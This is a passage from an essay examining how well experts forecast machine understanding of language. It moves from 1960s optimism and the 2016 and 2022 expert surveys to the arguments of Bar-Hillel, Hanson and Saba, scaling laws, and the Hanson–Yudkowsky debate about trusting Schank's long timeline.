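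Muehlhauser read many of the original sources and concluded that there really was hype about AI, and that it peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1962 he expected an explosive development in science around 1978. By 1970 his estimate for a machine far smarter than any person was 1994, give or take ten years.

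Later writers often exaggerated the hype in early forecasts. They like to quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage, Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face contact. Another example is the three-to-eight-year forecast attributed to Minsky, which he denied making.

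The earliest poll also shows that not every expert was optimistic. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, since no such machine existed by 2022. The largest group was right, but the poll doesn't show how much longer than 50 years its members expected to wait.

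Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. Silverstein drew the same lesson in 2004 when he cited the disappointed hopes of the 1960s.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 is a better test, because it covered 32 fairly specific tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the median predicted date for each task with his best estimate of when a machine had first done it. A panel of judges helped him in some cases. He judged the experts "just right" overall, counting six tasks that had come earlier than predicted and six that had come later. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, had fallen outside the experts' 90 percent range.

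The 2023 grading came too soon to judge many of the forecasts, because a task that experts expected in 2026 could only have been achieved early or still be open. The next table shows the language tasks, with a rough update to December 2026. Some of Alexander's dates are slightly earlier than the survey team's published dates, presumably because he used the median answer while the team fitted curves.

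| Task | Date given in 2016 | Alexander's grade in 2023 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that a web search can answer | 2021 | Done in 2022 | One year late |
| Telephone banking as good as a human's | 2022 | Not done | Late; unclear whether done |
| Translating text like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | Not done | Done; up to three years late |
| High school history essay | 2023 | Done in 2023 | On time |
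| Transcribing speech in many accents | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Four years early |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Four years early |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Four years early |
| Explaining a program's moves in a game | 2026 | Done in 2022 | Four years early |
| Reading a passage aloud like a human | 2026 | Not done | Probably done |
| Learning to translate a new language from subtitled films | 2026 | Not done | Unclear |
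| Deciphering a language from a Rosetta Stone | 2036 | Not done | Not yet due |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | Not done | Not yet due |

For language, Alexander's verdict still holds fairly well. Most of the measurable errors are four years or less, in both directions. Alexander counted a task as achieved only once somebody had done it, while the survey asked when it would be feasible. By the survey's standard, the tasks arrived earlier than Alexander's dates imply, so the experts were probably a little too pessimistic.

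The verdict is badly wrong for mathematics. In 2017 Alexander noted on his blog Slate Star Codex that the experts put original mathematical research by AI almost fifty years away and playing *Angry Birds* only three. His table gives 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a top journal and 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, about forty years ahead of the 2066 date.

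Even the good results for language may be partly due to experts answering in round numbers. In Alexander's table, 15 of the 32 median dates are 2026, exactly ten years after the survey. Someone who answered "ten years" for each of the ten language tasks forecast for 2026 or earlier would have done about as well as the experts.

The 2022 survey gives more reason to doubt the forecasts. Researchers answered the same questions, and their median forecast for 16 of the 32 tasks was exactly five years away. ChatGPT came out three months later, and Alexander's judges decided that it could do five more of the tasks, most of which involved answering questions or explaining something. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. They had also predicted that it would be 2027 before a program could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although one had reached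 that standard in 2019.

Alexander connects this with Platt's Law, the observation that AI always seems to be about 30 years away. If people choose a number of years that sounds sensible, their predicted dates will move back as time passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical date moved back by three years. It would have moved by six if experts had simply given the same number of years again, and not at all if they had learned nothing new and remembered their old answers. The 2016 survey may therefore have done well partly because progress happened to match what sounded sensible.

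### Forecasts from the last 18 months

Errors are harder to excuse in forecasts for the next year or two. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, by a small margin.

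Todd, who writes about AI, took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and has published his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most other forecasters had been even more cautious. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

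He gave two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a benchmark, going from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees a rise of two points and expects two more will predict far too low a score. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

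"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Todd himself notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth, and his own revenue forecast may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own much bolder scenario and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. None of these forecasts was about understanding language, but they show that experts can underestimate progress even over a year or two.

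### What can't be done in two years?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that human-level AI was very far off. To find out how much they could rule out, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years.

After a silence, two panelists answered tentatively. One said a robot wouldn't put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas. Programs had recently scored 50 to 60 percent on them, and this panelist felt "quite confident" that no technique would raise that to 80 or 90 percent within two years.

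According to the essay, an unexpected breakthrough came a few months later, with a score still below 80 percent. Yudkowsky cites a paper from around that time with a score of up to 70 percent. These early scores probably came from different sets of sentences, since *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original set, 57.1 percent, to 2018.

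When the essay came out in October 2017, about one year of the panelist's two-year forecast remained. The forecast was right, since the best score on the standard test was 72.5 percent in May 2019. But in June 2019 a program scored 89.0 percent on a closely related test, according to Kocijan and colleagues, and in November another passed 90 percent on the standard test. A three-year forecast would probably have failed.

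Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panelists had no real model of future progress behind their long timelines. But they may have needed time to think, because to answer well they had to find the easiest task that was still safely out of reach and decide how sure they had to be to count as "very confident". Demis Hassabis was also in the audience, and his company, DeepMind, might have taken any answer as a challenge. And a long-range forecast doesn't always depend on short-range ones. Climate scientists can predict warming over decades without knowing next month's weather, although they can test their models against past climates, and the panelists had nothing comparable.

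Yudkowsky also argues that inventions look distant even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. These examples show that an expert working on a problem can be off by decades just before it is solved, but they don't show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were wrong.

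### Why knowing a field doesn't help much with dates

Psychologists have studied which kinds of expert deserve trust. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found that experts such as weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, known for exposing errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of firefighters, tried to settle their differences. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition if their surroundings are regular enough to be predictable and they get plenty of practice with prompt feedback.

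Armstrong and Sotala used this research to list the conditions that favor good judgment, including repeated tasks, quick feedback, problems that experts can break into parts, and objective ways to analyze them. Charniak's work on parsers met all of these conditions. He could run a parser on a set of sentences, compare its trees with a linguist's, fix something and try again. But someone who forecasts when machines will understand language may do it only once or twice in a career, and won't live to check a forecast of a century. Todd's improvement within a few months shows how much feedback can help.

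Political forecasting has a similar problem. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) writes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. Tetlock then collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. In a 2005 book, he reported that the experts did little better on average than simple rules, such as assuming that things would stay the same. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

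Simple rules often beat experts in other areas too, even when the rules use criteria that experts supplied. Muehlhauser (2016) cites a large review of past technology forecasts, in which extrapolating measured trends usually worked better than asking experts. But language understanding had no obvious trend to extrapolate. Parsing scores rose for decades, though nobody knew what score would amount to understanding.

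Muehlhauser also noticed that when he discussed timelines with other people, he sometimes seemed to change their minds about one of their reasons, but they rarely changed their predicted date. This suggests that their dates hadn't come from those reasons, and he acknowledged that the same might be true of his own forecasts. He gave a 70 percent chance that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away.

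Forecasting is harder still when success depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that mainly takes time and money, which people can schedule reasonably well, from work that needs a new insight. A company that has made video games can estimate when it will finish another, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. Yngve had refused to predict when fully automatic translation would arrive for the same reason.

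The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge expected machines to need common sense to solve it. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that they hadn't anticipated how powerful neural networks would become, or what subtle patterns language models would find in text. The programs that passed the test were built on transformers, which didn't exist when the designers proposed the test.

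## The arguments that language would take very long

Some people who expected language understanding to take a long time explained why, and their reasons can now be checked. Some of their arguments relied on a premise that has since proved false. Others identified a real obstacle, but engineers got past it in a way the forecasters hadn't considered. A few arguments still hold, but only for a narrower claim than the original one.

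### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a sentence from a short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A translation program has to choose too, unless the target language has one word for both.

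His argument runs as follows:

1. To translate some ordinary sentences correctly, a translator needs facts about the world, such as the sizes of pens and boxes.
2. A machine can have these facts only if people write them in.
3. There is no end to such facts, so people can't write them all in.
4. Therefore, no machine will translate as well as a qualified person in the foreseeable future.

When colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The supply of facts is endless, since someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. But he pointed out that people infer these facts rather than store them. A machine would therefore need a way to make the inferences rather than an endless memory,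 and he knew of no serious proposal for how to do this. Macklovitch (1995) also noted that a program must be able to reason with the sizes as well as know them.

Bar-Hillel also explained why neighboring words aren't enough to determine a word's meaning. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing instrument will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

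Bar-Hillel also distrusted progress because he expected the last 20 percent of the problem to take many times the effort of the first 80, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Suppose a program settles 16 of the 20 words in a Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. It has cut the possible versions from tens of thousands to 3⁴ = 81, which makes most of the work seem done. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy".

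The weak point of the 1960 argument is the claim that people would have to write the knowledge in. Bar-Hillel (1953) had already written that full automation would take trillions of bits of storage, programming techniques that let the machine improve by learning, or some combination, but he didn't discuss learning in the 1960 argument. Language models turned out to combine the two. GPT-3 consists of 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

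Programs can now choose the right meanings of words without anyone entering the facts, which is evidence against Bar-Hillel's argument. His pen sentence is a poor test, because it has been in print since 1960 and models may have seen it in training. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, tested 57 models on many other words. Each model saw a word in context, with a list of its dictionary senses, and had to pick the intended one. The best model was right 95.6 percent of the time. The list makes the task easier, but Bar-Hillel had also assumed that his program knew the two meanings of "pen".

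For years, scores on this task seemed to support the 80% fallacy. The best specialized systems stayed between 79 and 83 percent, and researchers assumed that the systems' design was limiting their scores. Philippov and colleagues used leading language models to correct the labels in the older systems' training data, then retrained those systems without changing their design. Scores rose by several points, so bad labels had caused part of the plateau.

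Many of the remaining errors are cases on which experts disagree too. Three lexicographers reviewed the most doubtful test items, and Philippov and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.537, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Merging senses that differ only slightly raised both agreement and accuracy, and a top model then did about as well as the experts. The model still did worse than the experts on the finest distinctions, which are narrower than the one between a playpen and a writing pen.

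In *Real-Time Indoor Object SLAM with LLM-Enhanced Priors* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the length, width and height of everyday objects in meters, and used the answers to help a program map a room. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists size and weight among the things language models get wrong, though the studies it cites for this are mostly from 2021 to 2024.

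Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) compared machine and human translations in 15 language pairs, partly on texts selected for difficulty. Professional annotators placed the human translations in the top group in only six pairs, so at least one machine did better in each of the other nine. Machines still had trouble with transcribed speech, nonstandard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Better human translators might have beaten the machines, but Bar-Hillel was wrong to say that machines would never come close.

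Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument held up better. Translation does need knowledge of the world, and Charniak's experience suggests that people can't write all of it down. Machines failed to match good translators for decades, as Bar-Hillel had said they would. Engineers avoided having to write the knowledge down by having machines learn it from text.

### Many small innovations

Hanson, commenting on Schank's change of mind, described a different argument as the standard view of experienced AI researchers:

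1. Human-level ability takes a very large number of separate innovations, most of them small.
2. Researchers make these innovations at a fairly steady rate.
3. People who have worked in the field for decades can tell roughly how many are still missing, and it is a lot.
4. Therefore the wait will be long, and an early surprise is unlikely.

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson added that researchers couldn't yet reproduce all the small, messy things that insects do, although they had enough computing power for an insect's brain. He inferred that even an insect's intelligence consists of many separate tricks.

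For language, the doubtful premise is that the innovations are numerous and small. Hanson had said that examples of a single innovation greatly improving a whole system could change his mind. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for such innovations in language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They measured the factor by which each innovation reduces the computing power a model needs to predict text equally well.

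In one study, researchers removed recent improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and found that most had saved less than half the computing power. They then compared transformers of various sizes with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word after another. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated that the factor was about 77 at 2017 computing budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. This may help explain why specialists underrated the transformer, since small experiments would have shown only a small part of its eventual benefit.

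Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. Since the factors multiply, each innovation's share depends on its logarithm:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 72 percent

Another innovation, a better balance between model size and the amount of text, contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two innovations make up 88 percent of the gain.

These figures are uncertain, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold. That would leave a factor of more than six unexplained, which many small improvements could account for. Predicting text also wasn't enough to make a chatbot. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, explains that GPT-3 hadn't learned that an answer should follow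 a question. OpenAI fixed this with tens of thousands of examples written by people and a second program that predicted how people would rate each response.

Even so, the list of major steps is short, and researchers took most of them within about ten years. The evidence Hanson asked for has appeared, and it refutes the argument as applied to written language. The argument may still hold for physical work, where robots lack many ordinary skills.

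### Words without meaning

The octopus thought experiment and others like it suggest that progress on language tasks is beside the point:

1. A program trained only on text learns how words relate to other words.
2. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside the text.
3. Nobody can learn that relation from the text alone.
4. Therefore, better prediction of text never becomes understanding.

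If this argument is right, programs trained only on text will never understand language, but it doesn't support any date for other machines. To forecast a late date, someone would also have to assume, for instance, that researchers will take a very long time to connect language with sight and touch. Charniak might have accepted that in 2011, when he thought vision was the harder problem. But companies connected language with images in years rather than a century, although their models still process images less well than text.

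People who dispute the argument, such as Manning, mostly object to its account of meaning, because they think a word's meaning includes its connections with other words. Popescu-Belis accepts that the models' knowledge is "disembodied", in that it doesn't come from sensing and moving. He also notes that children hear at most a few thousand words a day and talk with other people constantly, while the largest models train on as much text as the greatest libraries hold. Yet he concludes that the models may understand language "in their own ways", depending on the criteria.

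Read as a forecast of behavior, the argument implied that a program trained only on text would not give sensible answers. Chatbots have refuted that forecast for most written questions. The claim about meaning itself still stands, because no performance could count against it, but it gives no basis for predicting when a machine will behave as if it understands.

### What speakers leave unsaid

Walid Saba, who has worked on language technology at IBM and AT&T, made a more technical case in 2021. In The Gradient's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, he called it futile to build ever larger language models. His main argument was this:

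1. Speakers leave out whatever they can assume their listeners already know.
2. To understand them, a listener has to fill in what they left out.
3. Machine learning can find only patterns that are in its data.
4. What speakers leave out isn't in the data.
5. Therefore, no amount of text will teach a machine to understand language.

Charniak's sprinkler conversation illustrates the first two premises well. The fourth premise is much weaker. People leave a fact out of one conversation and state it somewhere else, such as in a gardening manual or a children's book. An unstated fact also affects what people say next.

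In Saba's example, "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", the word "it" means the suitcase. If "big" replaces "small", it means the trophy. Saba argued that statistics can't tell the two sentences apart because opposites such as "small" and "big" appear in the same contexts equally often. But the sentences that follow them will differ, since people are more likely to write about finding a bigger suitcase after "small".

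Saba also estimated that a program would need to see about 40 million variations of the sentence, because it would have to learn about bags, suitcases and briefcases separately. Neural networks don't need to learn about each one separately, because much of what they learn about suitcases also applies to briefcases. A program that could solve such sentences without seeing millions of versions of each would be evidence against his argument. Neural networks had already passed 90 percent on Winograd schemas in November 2019, before he published.

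Saba also offered what he called a formal proof that learning and understanding are contradictory. Mathematicians have shown that, in a certain sense, a program can learn from data only if it can compress them. Saba said that understanding requires the opposite, because a listener has to expand a short message. But the compression and the expansion apply to different things. Training compresses a huge amount of text into a network, which then uses what it has learned to expand one message. People do something similar when they use years of experience with lawns to interpret a remark about a sprinkler.

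His last objection was that networks can't distinguish two descriptions of the same thing. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" refer to one man, but swapping them can make a sensible sentence ridiculous. However, a network can learn to distinguish the phrases because people use them differently.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models take account of unstated facts. The test grew out of a question that had spread on social media: should someone walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away? Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. But a model might answer "drive" merely because driving seems safer, so the researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the unstated obstacle. In one pair the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. A model that accounts for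 the obstacle should choose the more cautious option for the couch but not for the lamp.

The table shows how often people and five of the ten models chose the cautious option. A model whose choices were unaffected by the obstacle would have a difference of zero.

| Respondent | Obstacle present | Obstacle absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
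| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

All ten models scored far above zero, which they couldn't have done without access to the unstated facts. Nine scored lower than the human raters. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

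They also examined seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model that understood the problem would favor driving at every distance, but each model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as when the trip was for coffee. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the whole curve toward driving. Six of the seven wrongly favored walking at short range, and most didn't switch to driving until between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The models seemed to weigh the need for the car against the short distance, when that need alone should have decided the answer.

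Real text can also be harder than made-up examples. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), language models that solve Winograd schemas are worse at resolving certain pronouns in real text than systems trained specifically for that task. But those systems also learn from data, so the result doesn't support Saba's conclusion.

The evidence refutes his claim that machine learning is irrelevant to understanding, but not the narrower claim that most models notice unstated facts less reliably than people do.

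### Predicting text requires knowing about the world

Other people argued that the same statistical methods would lead to understanding:

1. What people write depends on the things they are writing about.
2. A program that predicts text very well must therefore pick up information about those things.
3. Training rewards every improvement in prediction.
4. Therefore, with enough training, a program will come to model what the text describes.

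Suppose Saba's trophy sentence continues "so they replaced the", and the program has to predict the next word. If the program can't determine what "it" refers to, the best it can do is give "trophy" and "suitcase" a 50 percent chance each. Its error, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct word, is then 1 bit. A program that determines this and gives the correct word a 99 percent chance has an error of about 0.01 bits. Training on billions of sentences favors whatever helps with such cases.

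The mathematician Warren Weaver made a related argument earlier, in a 1949 memorandum that helped start research on machine translation. He proposed, in a passage Bar-Hillel quotes, that anyone who can see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can decide what it means. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text. He was right about the machines of 1960, but language models overcome the objection because they use knowledge learned from all the other texts in their training.

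In 1999, almost twenty years before the first large language models, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued that a program able to predict text as well as people do could pass the Turing test. He suggested measuring progress in AI by how well programs compress text.

The word "must" is the weak point, because a program can often predict well by using shortcuts. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions don't reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. The car wash curves also look more like the result of weighing cues than of modeling the situation.

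As programs got better at prediction, they also got better at answering questions about what they read, as the argument required. Yejin Choi found far more good common-sense knowledge in GPT-3 than in GPT-2, although both had trained by predicting words. But the models that prediction produces are patchier than the argument suggests.

### More data and computing power

The argument about prediction doesn't indicate how long the training will take. A second argument for a short wait does:

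1. Methods that can use more data and computing power keep improving as they get more.
2. The supply of both will keep growing quickly.
3. Language understanding doesn't need anything that such methods can't learn.
4. Therefore, machines will understand language once there is enough of both, which will be fairly soon.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He predicted that cheap machines would match the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Sutton drew what he called a "bitter lesson" from the field's history. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* explains that researchers keep trying to build human expertise into their programs, and these programs keep losing to general methods with more computing power. In chess, for example, massive search on special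 hardware defeated programs built around chess knowledge.

In early 2020, before GPT-3 came out, researchers at OpenAI gave the argument a mathematical form. The error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve, which in later versions looks like this:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

L is the error, C is the computing power used in training, and L₀ is the part of the error that no program can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The constants a and b come from experiments. If b were 0.1, every tenfold increase in computing power would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error. The curve doesn't show which abilities correspond to a given error, so it couldn't be used to predict when machines would understand language.

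The supply of computing power was just as hard to predict. The thousandfold growth in the 20 years before Hanson's survey equals about 32-fold per decade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has since grown 4.1-fold every year, which is more than a millionfold per decade. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but at the older rate, a millionfold increase would have taken 40 years. Someone who accepted the whole argument in 2012 could therefore still have expected a wait several times too long.

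*Updating my AI timelines*, a post from December 2022, explains why a forecaster who had offered to bet against short timelines earlier that year had become less confident in a long wait. The forecaster had underestimated the benefits of scale and how quickly large companies might increase their spending. They had also expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where a single mistake can spoil the result. If each step is 95 percent reliable, for example, a 20-step argument is correct only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it is correct 82 percent of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can remove much of the obstacle.

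So far, models have kept improving as their computing power has grown. If they had stopped, that would have been evidence against the argument. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to reason, and software that lets them act as agents. In October 2026 he reported that all four were still working. But size doesn't fix every weakness, since the larger of the seven models in the car wash experiment did not consistently do better.

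Scaling also let engineers make progress without first learning how people understand language, which several long forecasts, including Schank's, had assumed they must do before building a machine that understands it. In the 1980s the leader of a speech recognition team reportedly said that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. Popescu-Belis concludes that even the success of chatbots has done little to explain how human minds process language. A forecaster who expected that explanation to take a century could still be right on that point.

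## When to trust the expert and when the argument

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a network could learn what speakers leave unsaid, so they may prefer to adopt the date forecast by someone who has spent decades on the problem. This is deference, which means accepting an expert's conclusion because the expert holds it, without checking the reasons. People defer to doctors and engineers all the time, and it usually works well.

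### The premises behind deference

Someone who defers to an expert about a date relies on four premises:

1. The expert has met the difficulty at first hand.
2. That experience is a guide to how long the work will take.
3. The date reaches us undistorted, as the expert's careful opinion.
4. No argument that we can check gives a better estimate.

The first premise was plainly true of Charniak and Schank, although the difficulty they had met was mostly in writing knowledge down by hand, not in having a machine learn it.

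The second premise is the weakest. Experts develop good judgment where they get prompt feedback, and nobody gets that when predicting a century ahead. Charniak could find a sentence that would defeat almost anybody's theory, because he had watched many theories fail. But neither he nor anyone else had seen a machine come to understand language, so no one knew what the last few years before success would look like.

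The third premise fails more often than people expect. Dostert wanted funding, and speech researchers withheld their first poll because of how funders might react. Schank admitted that he had given reporters an answer that felt safe. Charniak's forecast is secondhand, without his wording or a date, so anyone who accepts his estimate of a century is also trusting the person who passed it on.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what other arguments are available. In 1990 readers had few good arguments about timing. By 2020 researchers had published curves showing how prediction improved with computing power, and anyone could check whether later models followed them.

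People can also rely on both experts and arguments, and keep the two separate. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the funder Open Philanthropy, called one forecasting model the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. The phrase implies that he also had trust-based inputs and distinguished between the two.

It is reasonable to defer to an expert who reports that a method keeps failing and explains where it fails, but much less reasonable when the expert uses those failures to predict the year when machines will understand natural language.

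### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Schank, 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when to trust experts and when to trust arguments after Schank announced that he no longer expected machines as smart as people in his lifetime or his grandson's. Hanson quoted the statement on the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky and said it was close to his own view after nine years of AI research. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had told Hanson that he and Peter Norvig held much the same "old-timers" view, and had tried without much success to explain it politely at a conference of enthusiasts.

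Yudkowsky replied on May 31, 2008, in *A Premature Word on AI*. He asked what Schank thought he knew about research nobody had done yet, and how he thought he knew it. Schank didn't know the best solution, so he couldn't know the shortest time the work could take. AI seems very hard to people who don't know how to build it. Yudkowsky argued that turning this feeling into a confident forecast of a long wait would "express your ignorance as if it were positive knowledge". Someone who knows little should widen the estimate to include both shorter and longer times.

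Widening an estimate changes it a great deal even if the median stays the same. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of 100 years, but one is 80 percent sure that the wait will be between 50 and 200 years, and the other is 80 percent sure only that it will be between 10 and 1,000. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the first gives about a 0.1 percent chance of success within 20 years, while the second gives about 19 percent. The second also gives a 19 percent chance of waiting more than 500 years. A forecaster who follows Yudkowsky's advice to widen estimates therefore can't ignore the next two decades, even though the forecast is no more optimistic.

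Yudkowsky also thought Schank had revealed his carelessness by admitting that his early optimism was safe because nobody could prove him wrong. He argued that Schank had first made up an exciting prediction and later made up a gloomier one to match his disappointment. Hanson answered that Schank's criticism of his younger self didn't show that his older self was careless. Schank had at least noticed his earlier sloppiness, Hanson argued, while people can give in to that temptation without noticing.

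Hanson's main argument was that Schank had learned something about how fast AI work goes from a career spent trying to build general AI, and that such knowledge is naturally hard to put into words. This is a strong reply to Yudkowsky's demand for reasons, because good mechanics and chess players often can't explain their judgments either, and it would be foolish to ignore those judgments. Yudkowsky's best answer was to separate what Schank knew about the mind from what he said about the next sixty years. He compared this to the difference between Einstein's physics and Einstein's remarks about God. A chess player's hunches have held up over thousands of games, while the only clear test of Schank's sense of the pace was his ten-year forecast from about 1974, which turned out to be wrong.

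Yudkowsky and Hanson then argued about age. Yudkowsky, who was in his late twenties, called most of the field's elders formidable old warriors with "hopelessly obsolete arms and armor". Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky didn't apply this rule to people younger than himself, and that in twenty years he would put the ideal age twenty years higher. Yudkowsky denied thinking that the young were generally more trustworthy. He said he expected to pass his peak at forty and was writing partly for successors who were still teenagers.

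Hanson's guess turned out to be fairly good. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky portrays himself at 42 as a tired grandfather correcting "new kids", and claims that living through other people's failed forecasts taught him things that reading about them could not. Like the appeal Hanson had made on Schank's behalf, this relies on first-hand experience that younger readers couldn't easily check. It isn't quite a contradiction, since Yudkowsky was claiming experience of bad forecasts rather than skill at research.

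Since 2008, Yudkowsky's advice to widen estimates in both directions has held up much better on language than Schank's forecast. Schank expected specialized machines, such as one that knew every shipping accident, but within fifteen years a single program could discuss shipping accidents, poetry and tax law. A wider estimate would have allowed for this.

Yudkowsky was less successful at guessing how progress would happen. He wrote that it would come from understanding things that seemed mysterious, and gave the mathematics of probability and causality as examples. He treated "computing power" as a way of avoiding the problem. Yet language models improved largely because companies trained them with more computing power, and their makers still don't understand well how they work. His forecasting method was sound even though his picture of AI was partly wrong, which counts in the method's favor.

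The rest of the 2008 disagreement is unresolved, and Schank's forecast about his grandson's lifetime is still open. Hanson also thought it unlikely that a single AI would improve itself so fast that humanity's fate depended on it within months, and none has. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores their wider debate about such sudden jumps, concluded that Hanson's specific predictions had probably done slightly better. That verdict is about a different question from whether to believe Schank, but it shows that someone can be right about how to treat an expert's date and still be a mediocre forecaster in other respects.

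### Ten experts who share one reason

Hanson called Schank's opinion the standard view of people with long experience. The agreement of Brooks, Norvig and Hanson adds more weight to that opinion if all four reached it separately.

Imagine that there are only two possibilities, a long wait and a short one, and that a reader starts out thinking them equally likely. An expert on language is somewhat informative. If the wait really is long, there is a 60 percent chance that the expert will say "a century", and if it is short, there is a 40 percent chance. Hearing "a century" therefore multiplies the odds of a long wait by

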